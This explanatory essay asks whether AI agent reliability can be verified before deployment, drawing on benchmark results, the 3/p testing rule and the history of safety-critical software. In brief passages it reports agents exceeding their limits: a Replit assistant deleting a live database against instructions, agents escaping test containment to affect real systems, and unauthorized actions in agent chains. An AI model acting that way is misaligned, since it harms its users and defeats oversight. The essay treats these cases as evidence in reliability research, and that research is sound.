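# Can the reliability of advanced AI be verified before economic pressure forces its deployment?

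## What it means to verify reliability before deployment

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, over a stated period or number of tasks and under stated conditions. To estimate it for aircraft, reactors and cars, engineers define what counts as a failure, describe the conditions of use, and collect evidence from tests, mathematical proofs about the design and operating records. Researchers and standards bodies now apply the same approach to artificial intelligence, especially to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model operates software tools and so can change a booking or move money. Gathering the evidence takes time, and the companies that build and buy these agents have commercial reasons not to wait for it. Whether the evidence can be gathered before deployment depends first on what it must establish.

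### An agent that handles refunds

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and issues or declines the refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test version of such a shop, with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 software tools, seven of which change the shop's records. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

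The policy and the correct final state together make up a specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. A failure is any departure from it. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returns a tablet and asks for the $989.70 to be refunded to a credit card, and the agent agrees. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. This customer had paid by gift card, so refunding the credit card would be a failure, even though the customer asked for it.

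Measured reliability depends on how much the specification covers. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 69.29 percent reached the right outcome, but only 13.81 percent also followed the required procedure. For instance, a bank's agent might file a disputed charge correctly but omit a notice that US banking rules require in that case. The failure rate is therefore 31 percent if the specification covers only outcomes, and 86 percent if it also covers procedure. The higher figure is strict because any procedural lapse, however minor, fails the run. It also measures breaches of the researchers' encoded rules, not proven breaches of the law. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that τ-bench can be too lenient, since an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation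 breaks the policy but can still score as a success.

The specification also has to settle how to count cases that the agent passes to a human. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a handover as a success when the agent detects that it lacks a sound basis for an answer. That seems right for hard cases, but an agent that handed over every case would never fail under this rule. A specification that adopts it therefore also needs a requirement for how many cases the agent must finish alone.

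A failure rate is the probability of failure per task or per hour of operation. Forty wrong refunds in a month would be alarming in a shop with 200 requests and minor in one with 400,000, so Pan and colleagues don't treat counts of AI incidents as rates unless someone has also recorded the amount of use. Even a low failure rate can make at least one failure likely over many requests. If an agent fails on one request in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the chance that it handles 1,000 requests without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

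Operating conditions are the situations the system will meet and how often it will meet them. Suppose the agent fails on one in 1,000 ordinary requests but on one in 20 requests where the customer split the payment across two cards. If split payments make up 1 percent of requests, the overall failure rate is about 1.5 per 1,000. If a holiday promotion pushes them to 20 percent, the rate rises to nearly 11 per 1,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. Conditions can also shift within a task. One returns task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a version in which the return window turns out to be 45 days instead of 30, so one more item qualifies for a refund. In another version, the first refund comes back as "processing", and the agent has to check whether it went through.

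### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. Yao and colleagues distinguish the two by running the same task several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that gets a task right nine times in ten, independently each time, pass@3 is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 percent, and pass^3 is 0.9³, or 72.9 percent. A programmer who can check each attempt and discard the bad ones can rely on the first number, but a shop whose agent handles refunds can't, because every attempt affects a customer.

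Current agents show the same split. In *E-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks with software tools, the top-ranked model, Kimi-K3, solved 88 percent of tasks at least once in three tries and 59 percent all three times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, call the first rate the ceiling and the second the floor.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent tends to fail on the same tasks or on different ones each time. In the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25 percent on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2 percent of the time (0.61⁸), so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. This pattern is preferable because, as Princeton University's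 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, a fixed and identifiable set of bad tasks permits a targeted remedy, such as sending those cases to staff, while failures that occur on different tasks each run do not.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats reliability as independent of raw capability. This has some merit, since a plain web form that refunds unopened items within 30 days and refuses everything else has almost no capability and could be extremely reliable. But the independence is partly built into the paper's measures. Its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. For engineers who certify machines, and for a shop counting its wrong refunds, reliability has to include success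 on the task.

Safety concerns how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues express the risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. One refund agent might overpay by $5 on every hundredth request, while another sends $50,000 to a stranger on every ten-thousandth. The second fails one-hundredth as often but loses an average of $5 per request, compared with five cents for the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

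### Verification, validation and certification

Verifying the refund agent means producing evidence, to a stated level of confidence, that it meets its specification. Validating it means checking that the specification is right for the intended use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an AI testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats both as kinds of evaluation, which means judging a system against documented criteria by a documented method. Testing is one such method. Certification is a decision by an authorized body that the evidence meets a standard. Aircraft systems must be certified as meeting set reliability targets before they enter service.

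An agent can pass verification and still act wrongly if the instructions it is tested against are wrong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the operator tells the agent never to say that the shop has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. The policy rules out the refund this customer wants, and nobody has sent anything to Finance, so an agent that obeys lies to the customer. More tests against the same instructions would only add to the evidence that it obeys. The benchmark scores obedience here as wrong, which is a judgment about what the instructions should have been.

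The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are still unsettled in AI. NIST was asking for public comments on them in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*.

Evidence of reliability comes from tests, proofs and experience in use, and each supports a different kind of claim. Tests can show that the failure rate is probably below some figure under conditions like those of the test. Proofs can show that a stated property holds for every input they cover, provided their assumptions are true. Experience in use shows how often the system has failed with real customers, which is a guide to future failures only if future use resembles past use.

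A shop could use all three on different parts of the same agent. *LedgerAgent* describes a gate, a layer of software between the model and the shop's records that checks each proposed change against the policy. The gate returned the $989.70 credit-card refund for correction. Such a gate is ordinary code, and a programmer might well prove that it never allows a refund to the wrong payment method. Nobody could offer a similar proof for the model's whole conversation with the customer. NIST's outline describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable".

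### Why a flight controller is easier to specify

A flight controller uses readings such as airspeed and pitch to move the aircraft's control surfaces. Its designers can list the inputs, give each a range, and write down what the output should be across those ranges, using a theory of flight that predicts how the aircraft will respond.

A general-purpose model has no such list. People use it for refunds, legal drafts and chemistry homework, and its developer learns about many of these uses afterwards, if at all. This splits the relevant knowledge, as NIST's outline describes. The developer understands the model but not what resellers and customers will do with it, while the customer knows the use but lacks the developer's insight into the model. Some requirements are also hard to turn into tests. It is easy to check that a model issues no refund above the price paid, but not that it treats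 the customer fairly.

Restricting the model to refunds helps, but considerable work remains. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks set in a simplified, invented shop. To make sure that each task had exactly one right answer, Yao and colleagues ran each one more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate for ambiguity. Researchers at Princeton University still found grading errors later, which made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved.

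The model's behaviour is also learned. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to interpret a policy, so nobody can inspect that rule line by line. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts this with aeronautics, where testing confirms that a system behaves within well-understood theoretical limits. Nguyen argues that in AI, testing substitutes for that understanding. An engineer can therefore infer less from a passed test about similar, untested cases. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may mishandle "end my plan".

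Finally, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and an agent can succeed at a request and then fail at an identical one. US aviation rules, by contrast, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so one correct response to an exact input and internal state shows that the software will always handle that case correctly. Testers can still measure an agent's reliability, but they have to repeat each case, and they get a probability instead of the yes or no they would get for flight software.

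### Before which deployment?

Deployment means putting a system to real work, which happens gradually. The shop's staff might first try the agent on old orders, then let it draft replies that an employee approves. Later it might issue small refunds to 5% of customers, then to everyone, and the company that built it might sell it to other shops with other policies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". By that standard, the agent is already deployed when it drafts replies for approval, and a new model is deployed when its developer uses it for internal work.

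Each step changes what the evidence has to show. In the default mode of *CXBench*, the agent only prepares a draft, and separate software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. In the other mode, the agent submits the change itself. The model is the same in both modes, but the second has one less safeguard against a wrong entry. The Princeton researchers similarly argue that an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist an employee but not to replace one.

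The line between testing and deployment can blur. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their nominal containment or used available network access to affect real systems, so a test meant to come before deployment had consequences outside the test. They also argue that when the shop changes the model, the prompt, the policy or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply, and someone has to retest the affected parts.

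"Before deployment" therefore needs a scope and a date, and the reliability claim needs a number. For the refund agent, the claim might be that, with 95 percent confidence, this version fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests for refunds of up to $200, under the current returns policy and with the shop's usual mix of customers. Ninety-five percent confidence means that the statistical method used to calculate the bound gives a correct bound 95 times in 100. The shop would need the evidence by the day the agent starts issuing refunds without an employee's approval. A weaker claim, such as one failure in 50 with an employee checking every draft, might be enough months earlier. For a general-purpose model on general release, the use is the hardest part to specify, because the release covers tasks that nobody has listed. For any advanced AI system, the question is which claim about its failures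 someone can establish, at what confidence, for which use, and by when.

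## How reliable AI systems are and how reliable they would need to be

A shop that wants its AI agent to make fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 needs a reason for that number. It might come from an industry standard, from the error rate of the staff the agent would replace, or from how much the shop can afford to lose over all the refunds it expects to make. An agent can meet a limit set in one of these ways and badly miss one set in another.

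### What counts as reliable enough

Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets its target as an absolute rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so the target only makes sense for a fleet. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one catastrophic failure about every 20 years.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, for example by shutting down a process that overheats. It sorts the safety functions these systems perform into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the failure rates that each level allows. The rates are per demand for functions that act only when triggered and per hour for functions that run continuously.

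| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | under 1 in 10 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | under 1 in 100 | under 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | under 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100 million |

An emergency shutdown system may go years without a demand, while a busy refund agent might get 1,000 requests in an hour. If each request counts as a demand, fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000 looks like SIL 3. But at one failure in 1,000, the busy agent would fail about once an hour, which is 100,000 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. Developers also can't simply apply these limits to a language model because, as Ladkin points out, the standard sets them for whole safety functions, including hardware, and only for random failures. It treats software failures as systematic and gives no numerical target for them.

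Comparing AI with people avoids the need for a universal reliability threshold, but it requires measuring how well people do the same work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The standard for refund clerks might be lower than the one for Epoch's researchers. But even a model that matched the clerks' error rate wouldn't necessarily carry the same risk, because ten clerks will tend to misread different parts of a returns policy, while ten copies of one model may all misread the same part.

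The remaining standard is expected harm, which is the failure rate times the number of uses times the average cost of a failure. Suppose that sending a customer's bank details to a stranger costs a shop $100,000, and that the shop will accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year from such errors. It can tolerate one error every ten years. That is one in 10,000 requests if the shop handles 1,000 requests a year, and one in 100 million if it handles 10 million. To keep total harm low, a developer whose model runs in thousands of shops therefore needs a much lower failure rate than any one of those shops does.

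### Fifteen models, five runs per task

To find out how reliable agents are now, Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from safety-critical engineering and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
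| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and running time stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats or tool interfaces, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80 percent confidence goes with 80 percent success |
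| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for grading errors. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed the format of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished, and used a language model to judge rule violations.

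The outcome-consistency score compares how much an agent's results vary across runs of the same task with the most they could vary. Suppose a customer makes the same valid refund request five times under identical conditions, and the agent approves it three times. Its success rate p is 0.6. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here and at most 0.25. The score is one minus the ratio of these two numbers, or (2p − 1)², which equals 0.04. An agent that succeeded every time on 60 percent of tasks and failed every time on the rest would have the same accuracy but a score of 1. A score measured over only five runs also tends to be too high. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

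Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated and broke the rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models also handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording a request, which should be harmless, still made many of them less accurate. Consistency between runs hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

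Better calibration doesn't always help a shop decide which cases to send to staff. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on every request and succeeds on 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which requests it got wrong. To identify those, the shop needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning that it tends to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

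The flat consistency result is weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks, because the score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, even though customers are much better off with it. Consistency may therefore have stayed flat partly because models started to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

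Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged violations makes mistakes, and other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics. The team set temperature to zero where possible, which reduces randomness in how a model picks its words. Agents that need a higher temperature to be most accurate may be less consistent than these results suggest.

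### Easy questions, asked more than once

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency on much simpler tasks and tested more recent models. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4 percent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. All five models solved every family at least some of the time, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from inability.

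These rates probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in at least one of four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text should do better. Still, the best model was inconsistent on about one family in 13.

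### How reliability falls with the length of a task

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how reliably models complete tasks of different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model may finish much faster. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

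Time horizons have grown quickly since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and often has to guess how much time people would need for them. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

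The human completion times used to measure time horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

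METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate can be made from METR's curve for GPT-5, which assumes that the odds of success fall as a fixed power of task length. Those odds are 4 to 1 at 25 minutes and even at 137 minutes. Extending the curve to odds of 99 to 1 gives a task length of about half a minute. The true figure could be quite different. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

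Horizons also appear to be much shorter on real work, where goals are less clear and no program can check the answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from METR's trend and a general index of capabilities, and estimates that the best models in September 2026 have an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI estimates for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's estimate (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times. Reliability also varies with the kind of work, so an average can mislead. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but fail on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

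### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps. If an agent has to get all 100 steps of a task right and has an independent 99 percent chance of success at each step, it completes the task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete the task 99 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.99 percent of the time (the 100th root of 0.99), which means cutting its errors from one step in 100 to about one in 10,000.

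The calculation underestimates the agent's success rate if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent fails at 10 percent of the steps in one task out of ten and makes no errors in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but the agent now completes about 90 percent of tasks. Real agents show some clustering. On METR tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

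An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than the formula predicts. If it catches 90 percent of its errors in time, its effective error rate falls from 1 percent per step to 0.1 percent, and it completes about 90 percent of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99 percent of them, it has to catch 99 percent of its errors. That is plausible when a program crashes or a test fails, since the agent can see the problem and try again. It is much less plausible when the agent has misunderstood the request. A repair may also come too late, for example if the agent has already transferred money.

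A second agent can check the first, but the check is less effective if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent misses one error in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error only once in 10,000. If the checker overlooks half of the errors that the first agent misses, both miss one error in 200. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is not safe to estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their individual failure rates.

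### Whether more capability will bring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work even as models make fewer mistakes. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect and that, until that changes, equally accurate models can differ in how predictably they fail.

That reply is right, but it doesn't settle how much reliability improves along the way. On Humanity's First Exam, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 80.1 percentage points for one model to 7.6 for the best. The most capable model from each company also broke the fewest rules in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success, and expects the same at higher levels. These results suggest that reliability improves with capability,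 probably by more than the flat consistency scores imply.

The harder problem for the objection is how long higher reliability would take to reach. On the extended curve for GPT-5, the 99 percent horizon is about 280 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, or roughly eight doublings. Cotra estimates that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If both the curve and that pace held, a task that the best model completes half the time would reach 99 percent success a little over four years later. Each further tenfold cut in failures would take about two more years, so one failure in 10,000 would be more than eight years away. The faster progress in 2026 would shorten the wait, but the results from real work at OpenAI and Google would lengthen it. Demonstrating a failure rate that low would also take far more trials than these benchmarks contain.

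Some failures may not become less common as AI systems become more capable. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI agents passed work down a chain. In some of these hierarchies, longer chains led to more unauthorized actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

People also change how they use agents as the agents improve. They may stop reviewing every output and hand over longer tasks, and both changes raise the standard an agent has to meet. If an agent cuts its errors from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, but its users then give it tasks of 1,000 steps instead of 100, it will still complete only about 37 percent of them.

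## How much testing a reliability claim requires

If the refund agent handles 1,000 test requests without a mistake, the shop still can't claim that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. An agent that fails on exactly one in 1,000 would have a 37 percent chance of passing the same test, so the result could easily be luck. A longer run without mistakes is stronger evidence, and the length needed depends only on the failure rate being claimed and the confidence level.

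### The 3/p rule

Let p be the failure rate that the shop wants to rule out. An agent with that rate passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough to bring that second probability down to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For 99 percent confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so n is about 4.6/p.

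If the agent fails once, the shop can still support the claim, but it needs more tests. An agent with failure rate p would fail at most once in n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 4.7/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failures (95%) | Tests with no failures (99%) | Tests with one failure (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
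| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

Before testing starts, the shop should decide how many failures to allow. If it plans to allow none but extends the test to 4,700 requests after a failure, it gives an unreliable agent a second chance to pass, and the real confidence level drops from 95 to about 92 percent.

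An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3/p requests without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. An agent therefore needs a failure rate far below the limit to be likely to pass.

The same arithmetic works for hours of operation. The strictest level of IEC 61508 allows fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. According to Ladkin, demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence requires 300 million failure-free hours (about 34,000 years).

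The more heavily a system is used, the more testing it needs. To show that it will average less than one failure over some period, testers need three times that period's use without a failure. A shop that handles 10 million requests a year and can tolerate one leak of bank details every ten years would therefore have to test 300 million requests without a leak, or 30 years of its own traffic.

These figures assume that the failure rate is constant, that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent tests. Running each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks 26 times would produce almost 3,000 conversations but cover only 115 situations. Even if the tasks were a random sample of customers' requests, a perfect score would support a claim of at most about one failure in 38 (3/115), not one in 1,000.

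Memory can also make tasks dependent on one another. The reliability model in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes independent tasks, so it excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. The refund agent nearly meets this condition if it starts every conversation afresh and the shop counts each whole conversation as one test.

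### One failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, the average wait for a failure would be about 1.14 million years with one unit on test. With 10,000 units it would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

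Those figures are the average time to a single failure, which is too little evidence for a confident claim. Demonstrating the same reliability with 95 percent confidence would take three times as long with no failures, or about 340 years on 10,000 units.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's initial belief with evidence. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the system and then sees it run for t hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours before failing. The observer would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

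An observer who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins. A good record with earlier systems justifies only part of that belief. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, there is still a one in 12 chance that it will fail on the next project.

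These are limits on what anyone can show before a system is used. The system may in fact be that reliable, and its operating record may eventually prove it. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

### Why repairs don't shorten the test

Testers usually fix the faults they find. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rate after each repair and uses it to predict the failure rate of the latest version, without testing that version from scratch.

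Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to project how failure rates fall as faults are repaired. One program, A1, failed on 98 percent of its inputs after one repair and on 0.08 percent after six. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. An aircraft system that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure rate below about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) inputs to meet the one-in-a-billion target. On the same trend, A1 would reach that rate after 23 repairs.

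Testers can't repair a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates extend a trend based on six repairs far beyond the data.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system in which the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

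A repair can also introduce a new bug. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do and tests run before the fix give no information about it. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests run since the last fix.

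That caution applies even more to AI. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that conventional bug fixing is impossible for learned systems, because nobody can find the faulty line in a network's parameters. A developer can retrain the refund agent on the requests it got wrong, but this changes parameters it also uses for other requests. If the agent fails on test 2,901 and the developer retrains it, the 2,900 tests it passed before that provide little evidence about the retrained agent. A gate that blocks one kind of wrong refund is a more contained repair, since a programmer can see which actions it affects. Even then, the agent may respond badly to being blocked, so the shop would have to test the agent and the gate together.

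### Slow systems that can be tested fast

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that will receive few inputs needs few tests, so testing it may be feasible if each test is quick. They calculated the average wait for one failure, using the same target as before and a tenth of a second per test.

| Inputs in service | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
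| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They thought the lower rows were optimistic. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also need time to check each answer.

The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor is a good candidate for such testing because it has to act only when something goes wrong. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, this software was originally required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test of this size, but only after licensing. The experts who assessed the software beforehand agreed that their evidence supported a claim of only one failure in 1,000 demands. The requirement was relaxed to that level, which a review of the wider plant had found good enough.

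AI agents fit the exception better than most machines. Refund requests are separate tasks, a developer can run thousands of identical copies of the agent, and another model can play the customer. Suppose a test conversation takes two minutes and costs 10 cents, and the developer runs 10,000 copies at once. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cost $300 and take two minutes. Ruling out one in a million would cost $300,000 and take ten hours, and ruling out one in a billion would cost $300 million and take about 14 months.

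Long tasks are much more expensive to test. If a task takes the agent eight hours and costs $100, ruling out a failure rate of even one in 10,000 costs $3 million.

### When the judge becomes the weak point

Conventional software went through a similar change earlier. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about other parts of the test then became more important. Testers had to ask whether they could trust the test harness, the software that runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each answer is correct.

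They also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The lowest rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing they can do.

For the refund agent, the oracle might be a program, another model or a member of staff. If it misses half of all failures at random, the shop can compensate by running twice as many tests. But no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure the oracle never detects. Suppose the agent tells one customer in 10,000 that a refund is on its way when it isn't, and the oracle checks only whether the shop's records are correct. The agent could pass three billion tests and still fail one customer in 10,000.

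False alarms also take time to review. An oracle that wrongly flags one correct conversation in 1,000 will produce 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million. At five minutes each, staff could review those in 250 hours. Judging all 3 million conversations themselves at the same rate would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the test set-up can matter more than the amount of data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

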